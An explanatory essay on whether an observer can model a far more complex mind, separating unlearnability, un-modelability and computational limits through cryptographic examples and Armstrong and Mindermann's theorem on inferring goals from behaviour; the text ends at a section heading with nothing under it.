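# Can a mind far more complex than its observer be modelled? Unlearnable, un-modelable and uncomputable minds

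## What does it mean to model a mind, and what are the three limits?

To model a mind is to have a procedure that answers questions about it, such as what a person will do next, how a pigeon finds its way home, or what a chess program is aiming at. People model one another all day with little effort, and psychologists, biologists and engineers model minds deliberately. In most of these cases the observer is at least as complex as the mind being modelled, or is built in much the same way. It is less clear how well an observer could model a mind far more complex than its own, such as an advanced artificial intelligence or an intelligent species from another planet.

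An attempt to model a mind could fail for three reasons. The observer may never see the evidence that would show how the mind works. Every accurate description of the mind may be too large for the observer to store. Or the observer may have an accurate description but lack the time to work out what follows from it. Each obstacle has its own branch of mathematics. Learning theory covers how much evidence a learner needs, algorithmic information theory covers the length of descriptions, and complexity theory covers the number of steps in a calculation.

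### An argument about alien minds

The three-way distinction grew out of an exchange between Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. They were commenting on *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a post about how much an AI must know of human values to be safe. Shah thought it might need to know less than the post claimed. A human Alice can help a human Bob without knowing everything Bob would want on reflection, and Shah expected that she could help an alien too, with some mistakes but presumably no catastrophic ones. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that Alice would need an alien theory of mind, a way of inferring what the alien wants from what it does and says. Without one, she would only project human assumptions onto it. Shah answered that Alice should then learn the alien theory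 of mind first, and act very conservatively until she had. He thought it would be surprising if a highly intelligent Alice could not learn it.

Armstrong responded to the challenge in a post that split the claim in two. Under the strong unlearnability hypothesis, Alice could not learn an alien theory of mind even with infinite time and total rationality. Under the weak hypothesis, a smart and motivated Alice with plenty of data and resources could not learn it in a reasonable time. If the strong hypothesis is true, no improvement in Alice would help, because the evidence itself cannot settle the question. The weak hypothesis depends on time and resources, so it may hold for one Alice and fail for another who has better instruments or an extra century. Armstrong added that unlearnability comes in degrees, since a few missing details may not matter, and that it makes a difference whether Alice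 only watches the aliens or also talks with them. His main support was a story about an alien observer who misreads human beings. The story shows how such a failure might happen but not how likely it is, and Armstrong left open whether the problem has a solution.

One reader of the post replied that unlearnability was only one of several equally important questions. A mind might also be "un-modelable", the reader wrote, or a sufficiently precise model might exist but Alice would be without the resources to compute it, even if she found it. The reader also thought the post treated a theory of mind too much as something one either has or lacks. The reader suggested first asking how well people predict other people (a best friend, a stranger from another culture and generation, a whole population making a decision) and treating the answer as an upper limit on how well Alice could predict aliens.

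The call for specific predictions and a way of scoring them is sound. The upper limit is more doubtful. People predict their friends using only their brains and some years of acquaintance, but Alice may have recordings, instruments and computers, and on some questions she might do better than the alien's own friends. The reader also expects accuracy to fall as the aliens grow more complex, because less of their thinking can be simplified into something Alice can grasp. That expectation doesn't depend on the upper limit, and it is the idea that most needs testing.

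### Defining the three limits

The comment names the two additional limits without defining them, and defining them requires first saying what a model is. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a definition that is still useful in his 1965 conference paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. An object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest him. This relation involves the observer as well as the object and its model, and Minsky warned that leaving out the observer's purposes leads to circular definitions or vague talk of "essential features".

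A model of a mind is a procedure, usable by the observer, that answers stated questions about the mind to a stated precision. A procedure is "usable" if the observer could carry out each step, even if the steps would not finish in time. The observer's means are its access, observations, storage and computing time. They include its tools, so a scientist with a data centre has much greater means than the same scientist with a pencil.

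A mind is unlearnable for an observer when a good model of it exists but the observer cannot find that model from the observations and time available. For example, a man who never goes to sea may have one firm principle that would show itself only in a shipwreck. His neighbours could write the principle down in a line if they knew it, but nothing they see will lead them to it. In the strong sense, a mind is unlearnable when no observations at all would lead to the model. Armstrong's strong hypothesis is that alien wants are unlearnable in this sense.

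A mind is un-modelable when no sufficiently precise model exists that the observer could hold. Sometimes the shortest accurate description is too large for the observer to store, though an observer with more storage could hold it. In other cases no sufficiently precise model exists for any observer. If a woman makes every choice by tossing a fair coin, for example, nobody can predict her next choice with better than even odds.

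A mind is computationally out of reach when a sufficiently precise model of it exists and the observer could find that model, but cannot run it in the time available. Similarly, a tax office may publish every rule its officials follow, and a taxpayer who has all the rules might still be unable to work out the office's decision before the filing date.

### Behaviour, mechanism and goals

All of these definitions refer to "stated questions". Observers of minds tend to ask what the mind will do, what mechanism produces its behaviour, or what its goals and beliefs are. An observer can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others, as an ordinary telephone call shows.

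In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a phone call that Mrs Gardner answers in her kitchen. A bystander who hears only her side gathers that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The bystander predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The prediction is a bit risky but a good bet, and it rests entirely on an account of what the caller wants and believes. The bystander doesn't need to know anything about nerve cells. The account predicts only some of the behaviour, leaving open the route, the vintage and every word the two will say to each other in the car.

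Dennett compares the bystander with a Martian physicist of unlimited power, whom he adapts from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Martian computes the motion of every particle involved. He predicts that the same car will arrive in the same driveway, but only after working through a great many interactions the bystander knows nothing about, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. He knows the mechanism and the behaviour but has no notion of a dinner or a boss, so the bystander's success would look like magic to him. We could add a neighbour who has simply noticed, over the years, that the car pulls in at six. The neighbour can predict tomorrow's arrival fairly well without knowing the mechanism or the goals.

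Dennett thinks the Martian lacks something even though he can predict every movement. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martian foresees the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the dial. But indefinitely many other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and an observer who does not see this has missed a real pattern. Dennett considers that pattern an objective fact. Observers can choose whether to treat something as a rational agent, but their choice does not affect how well that treatment predicts its behaviour.

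Armstrong agrees that one can know the whole mechanism and still not know the goals, but he draws a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Dehumanisation errors*, he describes the human theory of mind as a shared way of inferring an agent's preferences from its policy, the full rule for what it does in every situation. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he says that neither the policy nor even the agent's complete algorithm is enough to deduce what the agent wants. The observer has to add assumptions, and people can infer one another's preferences because they happen to make much the same ones.

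A reader commenting on Armstrong's post asked how a mind could be unlearnable, since one could in principle understand a person perfectly by simulating them and recording their reaction to every situation. Armstrong answered that perfect prediction would still leave the person's preferences open. They misunderstood each other because the reader was asking about behaviour, while Armstrong's strong hypothesis is about goals and would survive even a perfect prediction of behaviour. Conversely, a proof that nobody can recover an alien's goals from its behaviour would not show that nobody can predict what it will do.

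### Describing the observer

Whether a mind can be modelled depends on the observer as well as the question. Five quantities describe an observer: access, observations, storage, computing time and tolerance, which is the error the observer will accept in the model's answers. A toy example shows how each can change whether modelling is possible. Suppose a box has a hundred switches and one lamp, and a fixed rule determines from the switch positions whether the lamp is on. The switches have 2^100 possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so a complete table of the box's behaviour would have that many rows.

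Suppose that the lamp follows the seventh switch. An observer with white-box access can look inside, see the wire and have a perfect model. An observer with black-box access sees only the switches and the lamp. If this observer can set the switches, and correctly assumes that only one controls the lamp, they can find it in seven trials by turning on half of the remaining candidates each time and checking whether the lamp lights. If they can only watch while somebody else uses the first three switches, they will never see what the seventh does, however long they watch. Access determines which observations are possible, and the number of observations is a further limit.

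Now suppose the maker filled in the table by tossing a coin for each row. There is no rule to discover, so an exact model has to contain the whole table, at one bit per row. It would fill about 160 million billion one-terabyte disk drives, so even an observer with unlimited access would run out of storage.

Computing time matters when a rule is short to state but takes a very large number of steps to run. Suppose the maker publishes a rule that scrambles the switch settings in a specified way, repeats this 10^30 times, and lights the lamp if the first switch ends up on. Unless someone finds a shortcut, an observer with an ordinary computer will never finish the calculation, even for a single setting of the switches.

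Finally, suppose the lamp stays off for every setting except one. The model "always off" is then wrong for one setting in 1.3 × 10^30, and most observers would call it perfect. But some observers may need to find the exception, perhaps because something dangerous happens there. An observer who tried a million settings a second without opening the box would take, on average, more than a million times the present age of the universe to find it.

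People, too, are easier to predict when we tolerate less precise answers. Dennett remarks that nobody can foresee a stockbroker's exact trades or the exact words of a politician's speech by asking what they believe and want, yet one may be very confident that this broker will not buy utilities today, or that this politician will side with the unions. Predictability also depends on the range of questions. Almost anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do if pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

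So we can't say whether a given mind can be modelled without specifying a question about it and the five quantities. Once these are fixed, whether the observer can answer that question is an objective matter, and the answer may be provable.

### Programs, descriptions and running times

Proofs of this kind use a few ideas from the theory of computation. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. For example, "Light the lamp if the seventh switch is on" is a very small program.

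A Turing machine is an idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. For example, to add one to a row of strokes, it moves right until it reaches a blank square and writes a stroke there. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so a proof that no Turing machine can do something also applies to every ordinary computer, however fast.

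Minsky used Turing machines to show that there is no paradox in a mind containing a complete model of itself. A Turing machine can be built to print its entire description and also carry out any other computation. It cannot analyse each of its own steps while taking them, because it would never get past the first, but with enough memory it can record a state and analyse it later. Even when a machine is modelling itself, then, having a complete model does not guarantee that it can run the model in time.

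The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, since "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount. The box's table in which the lamp follows the seventh switch is astronomically long but has a tiny complexity, while a table of the same length filled in by coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The computer scientist Shane Legg used Kolmogorov complexity to prove theorems about how complex a powerful predictor must be.

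Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks as a measure of how hard a mind is to model. It counts pure noise as highly complex, although noise contains nothing to understand, and it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes epiplexity, the amount of structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This excludes whatever remains unpredictable to that observer. On this account, computation alone can create information, because such an observer can have the card with the scrambling rule and still learn a good deal from being told how the lamp comes out. An observer with unlimited time could derive the result from the rule itself.

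An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n². It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor with each unit of size, as 2^n does. Suppose a host checks every pair of guests for old quarrels. This takes polynomial time, and with 100 guests there are 4,950 pairs to check. Checking every possible group of guests takes exponential time, because 100 guests can form 2^100 groups. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 40 trillion years. With a computer twice as fast, the host could invite roughly 40 per cent more guests and check all the pairs in the same time, but could invite only one more guest if checking all the groups.

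## Can one limit hold without the others?

The switch box showed that observers can fail for different reasons, but its coin-toss version combines two of them. A table with 2^100 rows is too large to store, and nobody could ask the 2^100 questions needed to read it. To show that the limits are distinct, we need cases in which only one of them stops the observer.

Three artificial responders show that one limit can hold without the other two. Each is a machine that takes a string of bits as a question and returns an answer. They are illustrations rather than minds, since they have no beliefs or goals and their answers look like noise. They don't show how often any of these limits would apply to a real mind.

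The same observer faces all three limits. She can ask a responder 10^9 questions a second, test 10^18 guesses a second on her computers, and store 10^15 bits (125 terabytes). She has fifty years and wants to be right nine times out of ten.

### A short rule with a secret key

Turing once set up a small program of this sort on a computer in Manchester. It replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the response to an untried number. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) quotes this challenge at its head and shows how to build a machine that resists such prediction, provided that a widely held assumption is true. Cryptographers now call the result a pseudorandom function. Anyone with a short secret key can compute it quickly, but an observer with limited computing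 time and no key cannot tell its answers from random ones.

The construction starts from a generator, a program that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still passes for random. The keyed responder feeds its secret 128-bit key into the generator and gets 256 bits back. It keeps the left half if the first bit of the question is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then feeds that half into the generator, uses the second bit of the question to choose between the new halves, and continues until it has used all 128 bits of the question. The first bit of the final string is its yes or no answer. The possible paths form a tree with the key at the root and 2^128 leaves, one for each question. The responder computes only the path for the question it is asked, which takes 128 runs of the generator.

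Suppose the observer knows this design and lacks only the key. Then a perfect model exists that would fit on a page and run in an instant. She can also collect more than enough evidence to single it out. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 200 answers, which she can collect in less than a microsecond, the chance that any wrong key still fits is below one in a billion trillion. But she has no quick way to get from the answers to the key. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 keys at 10^18 a second would take her a little over ten trillion years. She can't list all the answers either, because there are as many questions as keys.

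Goldreich and his co-authors proved that the answers are not only hard to predict but also hard to recognise when the observer sees them. In their test, she questions the responder as much as her time allows and then picks a new question. She is shown the true answer (the whole final string, not just its first bit) next to a random string of the same length, and has to say which is which. She cannot do noticeably better than chance.

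The proof uses a series of machines that range from the keyed responder to a completely random table. Each machine fills in every string at one level of the tree by tossing coins, and uses the generator only below that level. With the coin tosses at the root, the machine is the keyed responder, and with them at the leaves, it is the random table. An observer who could tell these two extremes apart would also be able to tell some pair of neighbouring machines apart. But neighbouring machines differ only in whether certain strings came from the generator or from coins, so her method would also distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which is impossible if the generator is sound.

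Nobody has proved that a sound generator exists. One exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to run backwards on a sizeable share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems very hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The observer can check a proposed key against her 200 answers almost at once, so if every problem that is quick to check were also quick to solve, she could find the key. Most of the evidence that one-way functions exist is that people with strong reasons to break ciphers have tried for decades without refuting the assumption.

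The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long keys, and it doesn't guarantee that 128 bits is long enough. Trying every key would take ten trillion years, but a cleverer attack on a particular generator might be much faster.

If the assumption holds, the observer can't predict the keyed responder noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even though it obeys a simple law and answers any question she likes. Goldreich and colleagues compare the task with physics, which may seem manageable because the laws are simple, we can choose our experiments, and an approximate law is good enough. This kind of unpredictability underlies the results in learning theory on rules that no efficient learner can acquire. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, list other applications, from authenticating messages to explaining why lower bounds in complexity theory are so hard to prove.

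The observer cannot learn the keyed responder in the time available, but would find the key with unlimited time. The responder is therefore a case of Armstrong's weak hypothesis, not his strong one.

### A table too large to keep

The maker of the table responder tosses a coin for each of 2^60 possible questions, about 1.15 × 10^18, and stores the results in a table, where the responder looks up each answer. The observer can ask every question in about 37 of her 50 years, and each lookup takes almost no time. But the full table takes up 144 petabytes, and she can store only one bit in every 1,153.

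If she wrote down the first 10^15 answers and guessed the rest, she would be right 50.04% of the time. She would do better to divide the questions into groups of 1,153 and record one bit for each group, showing whether "yes" or "no" was the more common answer. On average, the more common answer makes up about 51.2% of a group that size, so she would be right that often if she always gave it.

No scheme, however clever, can do much better than this. The proof uses the binary entropy of an error rate e,

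H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

which measures how many bits per question are still missing when a model is wrong a fraction e of the time. It is 0 for a model that is never wrong and 1 for a model that is wrong half the time, as a coin would be.

Let N be the number of questions and S the observer's storage in bits. Her storage can be in at most 2^S different states, and each state amounts to one complete set of predictions. For any one set of predictions, at most 2^(N·H(e)) tables differ from it in no more than a fraction e of the answers, if e is below one half. All her possible models together therefore cover at most 2^(S + N·H(e)) tables. The coin could have produced any of 2^N tables, all equally likely. Unless her models cover a reasonable share of these, she will almost certainly face a table that none of them fits. So, apart from a negligible correction, she needs

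S ≥ N(1 − H(e)).

With the observer's storage, S/N is about 0.00087, so H(e) must be at least 0.99913. When e is close to 1/2, 1 − H(e) is about 2.885(1/2 − e)². So e can be at most about 0.0173 below 1/2, and she can be right at most about 51.7% of the time. She would need about 33 times her present storage to reach 60%, and about 610 times, more than half the complete table, to reach her target of 90%.

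This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, because it comes from counting tables and models. A faster computer wouldn't change it, and neither would looking inside the box, unless the observer could keep the box and consult it, which would make it part of her storage. The bound applies to almost all tables but not every one, since the coin could have come up "yes" every time. It also applies only to accuracy over all the questions. If the observer cares only about a particular trillion of them, she can record those answers and always be right.

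Suppose the maker secretly replaces the table with a keyed responder that accepts only 60-bit questions. A perfect model would then need only the short program and its 128-bit key. If the generator is sound, the observer would do no better than before, and she could not tell that anything had changed. So an observer who fails to model something may be unable to find out whether a good model is too large for her or too hard to find.

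### A calculation with no known shortcut

The squaring responder uses a published number n, the product of two large primes that its maker keeps secret. It squares a starting number, divides by n and keeps the remainder. It then does the same to each new remainder, for 10^18 squarings in total, and returns the last remainder. The program fits on one line, and the observer has it. We also suppose that she has no record of past answers, because she could compute some new answers from them. For example, she could get the answer for 6 by multiplying the answers for 2 and 3, dividing by n and keeping the remainder.

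Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, devised this calculation to send a message into the future. Their examples include a bidder keeping an offer sealed until an auction closes and a diarist who wants fifty years of privacy. Their time-lock puzzle hides the key to the message behind a chosen number of squarings, which the solver has to do in order because each one needs the result of the one before.

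A small example shows how the factors help. If n = 55 and we start from 2, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and so on. After a million squarings, we need the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. Anyone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and replace the exponent with its remainder on division by 40, which is 16. The answer is the remainder of 2^16 = 65,536 on division by 55, which is 31. With numbers this small, the remainders soon repeat and anyone can find the factors. But if n has about a thousand digits, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time. The maker then needs several thousand multiplications, while the observer needs 10^18.

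As with the key, nobody has proved that she has no alternative. Rivest and his co-authors claimed only that they knew of no obvious way to split much of the work among many machines. Cryptographers have since shown that any speed-up would be as hard as factoring n, but only for a restricted kind of algorithm.

A public puzzle gives some idea of how well the calculation resists attack in practice. In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, to be opened when somebody solved LCS35, a puzzle Rivest designed to take 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls assuming that computers could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999 and would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. He therefore asked for about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken more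 than 800 years at the 1999 speed.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, fifteen years early. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives the computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Fabrot used an ordinary home-computer Intel processor. The Cryptophage group finished on 10 May after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip.

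Both solvers did all 80 trillion squarings, but Rivest had misjudged how long each one would take. Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times the 1999 figure, whereas Rivest's growth rates would have given a factor of about 22 by 2019. Rivest said in his talk that the forecast was within a factor of two, which is fair for the date of the solution. But Fabrot did not start until about 2016, so the forecast of computing speed was off by a factor of more than ten.

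Rivest's next puzzle requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a longer n, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). It would take about 150 years at Cryptophage's pace. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected time of at least 15 years, which allows for another large gain in speed.

At the same pace of roughly 15 million squarings a second, our observer would wait about 2,100 years for one answer from her model of the squaring responder. The model would certainly produce the answer, though far too late. By contrast, no general procedure can settle some questions about programs, such as whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

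### Time to find a model and time to run it

The observer lacks the computing time she needs for both the keyed responder and the squaring responder. With the keyed responder, she would need that time only once, to find the key, and every question after that would be easy. She has the squaring responder's program from the start, but would have to do the full computation again for each new starting number.

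Extra machines also help with only one of these tasks, the key search. Rivest and his colleagues considered using a key search as their time lock and rejected it, partly because N computers can divide up the keys and finish N times sooner. Searches for the 56-bit keys of the DES cipher show how much this matters. A public effort took 96 days to find one in 1997, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing $250,000 took 56 hours. With repeated squaring, Rivest and his colleagues write, "Having many computers is no better than having one." The observer's 10^18 guesses a second must come from an enormous number of processors. They can't share out the 10^18 squarings, which might otherwise take only minutes, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. She could use the processors to work on many starting numbers at once, but she would still wait 2,100 years for the answers.

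The squaring responder could also be called unlearnable, because a fast model of it exists, the one that uses the secret factors, and the observer can't find it. Whether that makes it unlearnable depends on whether we ask for any accurate model or for one that also runs in time. The observer already has an accurate model, so by the definitions used here the responder is computationally out of reach rather than unlearnable. The overlap comes only from the secret factors, and we could remove it by choosing a calculation with no known secret shortcut, such as applying a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) over and over, which Rivest mentions in his talk.

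Without a shortcut, though, the responder would have to do all the work itself and would be as slow as the observer's computer. If a responder answers quickly and an observer with its exact program can't match its speed, the responder has either a faster machine or a shortcut that she lacks.

Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time. The physicist Charles Bennett measures that separately, as logical depth. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines logical depth as the computation needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A coin-toss table has a long description but little depth, because a machine only has to copy it out. The answer to a squaring problem is very deep despite its very short description, unless someone finds a shortcut.

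The table below shows what would let the observer succeed within her fifty years. For the squaring responder, success means getting a single answer.

| Added resource | Keyed responder (unlearnable in the time) | Table responder (un-modelable with her storage) | Squaring responder (computationally out of reach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 128-bit key | Removes the limit | No help | No help |
| Storage for 1.15 × 10^18 bits | No help | Removes the limit, after 37 years of questions | No help |
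| More processors | Removes the limit if she has about 200 billion times as many | No help | No help |
| Faster processors | Removes the limit if they are about 200 billion times as fast | No help | Removes the limit if one is about 40 times as fast |
| The factors of n | No help | No help | Removes the limit |

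## Can all of a mind's behaviour leave its goals undetermined?

The three responders had no goals, so the observer only had to predict their answers. If a mind has goals, she may also ask what they are, and she may not find out even if she can predict everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's complete behaviour is compatible with any goals. Armstrong's strong hypothesis, that alien goals might be unlearnable even with infinite time, rests on this result.

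The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching them act. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, putting off unpleasant jobs and misjudging how long a task will take. An observer therefore has to work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how well they pursue it.

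### One choice and three explanations

The proof represents the two unknowns separately, as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, with higher numbers for actions the agent wants more. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is an explanation of a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and the agent's surroundings perfectly, so nothing the agent does can surprise her.

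The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy, and in her case they look like this:

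| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a helper who believed it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lower reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Either |

All three correctly predict every cup she will ever order, as does the more ordinary explanation that she would enjoy coffee more but orders tea out of habit.

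Asking her doesn't help, because her reply is also behaviour. If she says "I like tea", the greedy explanation is that she wanted to say so, and the anti-greedy one is that she would have preferred to say anything else. We can extend the greedy explanation to her whole life by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and a lower reward to everything else.

Some ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Many reward functions may also make the same behaviour best in one setting, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough other settings. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains even after the observer has seen the agent in every setting.

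Not knowing someone's goals can also lead a helper to do harm. Suppose a waiter knows only that the woman's rewards lie between −1 and 1. If he always brings tea, she may lose 2 points a cup, the largest possible loss. If he tosses a coin, she may still lose 1 point a cup on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

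The proof is short because it lets any rule count as a planner, including one that ignores what the agent wants. The main question is whether an observer has good grounds for ruling out such planners.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same evidence, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help determine a mind's goals from its behaviour.

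No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy. Each degenerate explanation needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be. For the indifferent one, the instructions are to set every reward to zero and follow the policy anyway.

A similar argument shows that preferring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a set of goals from its opposite. If we negate the reward function in any explanation and have the planner reverse the sign of whatever reward function it receives, the two changes cancel. The behaviour is the same, and the new explanation is hardly longer than the old one.

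This step is only semi-formal, because the number of extra instructions depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. For any two languages, the difference in program length has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number add at most a few bits. Most working programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

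Even in a reasonable language, the proofs show only that the explanations nearly tie. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so a degenerate explanation ten bits longer than the correct one would start at odds of about a thousand to one against. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann need the correct explanation to be much longer than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture and support with informal arguments. An explanation of a real person has to include the exact size of each bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about which choices are rational. And nobody has found a simple recipe for getting from behaviour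 to goals, despite a very long search.

A critic of the paper replied that these arguments show that the correct explanation is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. If a person's brain does contain goals and a planner, the shortest program for the person's behaviour may include both, and a degenerate explanation would have to include them too. The critic added that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since one can always write a "law" that lists everything that happens. Armstrong answered that the correct explanation also determines which of the person's actions are mistakes. This information makes the explanation longer unless there is a simple way to derive it from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

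The conjecture remains open, as the critic says, and Armstrong's answer supports it but doesn't prove it. But the objection is much weaker against the explanation with opposite goals, because that explanation is about as long as the correct one, whatever the correct one is.

### Normative assumptions

To choose between the explanations, an observer has to add an assumption about the agent's goals or planner that no observation could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. If we assume the woman tends to choose what she wants, we can reject the anti-greedy explanation, and if we assume she cares what she drinks, we can reject the indifferent one.

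Armstrong agrees that such assumptions easily remove the three degenerate explanations, but he expects slightly less degenerate ones to replace them until the observer has more or less specified the right answer by hand. Assumptions can also be wrong. If we assume that people's mistakes are random, a man who tries to quit smoking every January and fails every February will seem to want to smoke.

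Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is loose, since "she wants coffee" is a claim about her and not about what anyone ought to do, but inferring it from her behaviour also requires a further premise. They add that the theorem applies to human observers too, so the shared assumptions that let people infer one another's wants can't have come from observation.

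### An alien who misreads people

Armstrong's story about an alien observer, aAlice, shows what might happen without those shared assumptions. She notices that people say different things depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are calm or upset. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too.

She finds plenty of support for this. Some people calmly write that strong emotions are authentic, and she takes this as a rare honest remark from an insincere source. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them. Since the obedience matches the praise, she concludes that the praise is sincere and the mockery is a way of bonding with friends.

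If we took her aside and explained the mistake, she would discount what we said because we said it calmly and in private. She might even agree with us, since she thinks calm private agreement is only good manners, and it could take us a long time to realise she hadn't changed her mind. If we made a passionate speech in public instead, other people would contradict us, and the speech would sound odd because we had planned it calmly. She might then add to her theory a rule that such speeches are insincere. Armstrong points out that this rule would be roughly true, so she would have learned something correct about people and become harder to persuade.

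Several readers proposed solutions. One suggested ignoring what aliens say and watching how they trade or spend energy. Armstrong replied that an alien using this method on people would see them pass up many chances to make money and conclude that they don't want to be rich. The reader answered that people may not have noticed the chances, and that the alien could point one out and see whether they take it. But people may also have noticed a chance and forgotten it, or not known how to pursue it, and the alien needs some assumption to distinguish these cases from not caring.

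Another reader suggested finding facts that people have a motive to lie about, and checking whether their public or private statements are more often true. This is a better test because aAlice can check facts without trusting anyone. She would still have to assume that people who are privately honest about facts are also privately honest about what they want. That seems a modest assumption, and it might be enough to correct her.

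The story is therefore less conclusive than the theorem. Armstrong wrote it as a warning that two species may need stronger assumptions than they expect to interpret each other. It doesn't show that aAlice would be bad at predicting people. When a reader found her too confident, Armstrong replied that she might predict human behaviour much better than humans do.

### "But I know what I want"

One reader objected that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong answered that preferences are an interpretation of a system rather than a fact about it, though some interpretations are much better than others. The reader then accepted that his example left the problem unsolved, because an observer with the simulation would still have to identify which part of it "feels like" having preferences.

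He also asked what the owner of a brain could know that someone with an exact copy could not. I think this is the better version of the objection. The assumptions a person uses to interpret himself are in his brain, so they are also in the copy, and an observer who could find them would not need to invent her own. Armstrong largely accepts this. He thinks we could give an AI the human theory of mind by pointing to it in the brain, but we would need to know where it is. People's reports about themselves are also less reliable than the objection suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes.

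Another reader thought labelled examples would settle the matter. Anyone building an AI has to give it some examples of good and bad outcomes, and these would presumably teach it whether to trust calm private speech. Armstrong doesn't dispute that labels would help, since he regards them as another form of normative assumption. He says it is unclear whether a few simple ones would be enough or we would need many subtle ones.

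Labels are also easier to give to a machine than to an alien. An engineer can build a machine to treat certain inputs as correct. We can't do that to aAlice, who would hear our labels as further human speech and interpret them with the theory we were trying to correct.

### Translation and charity

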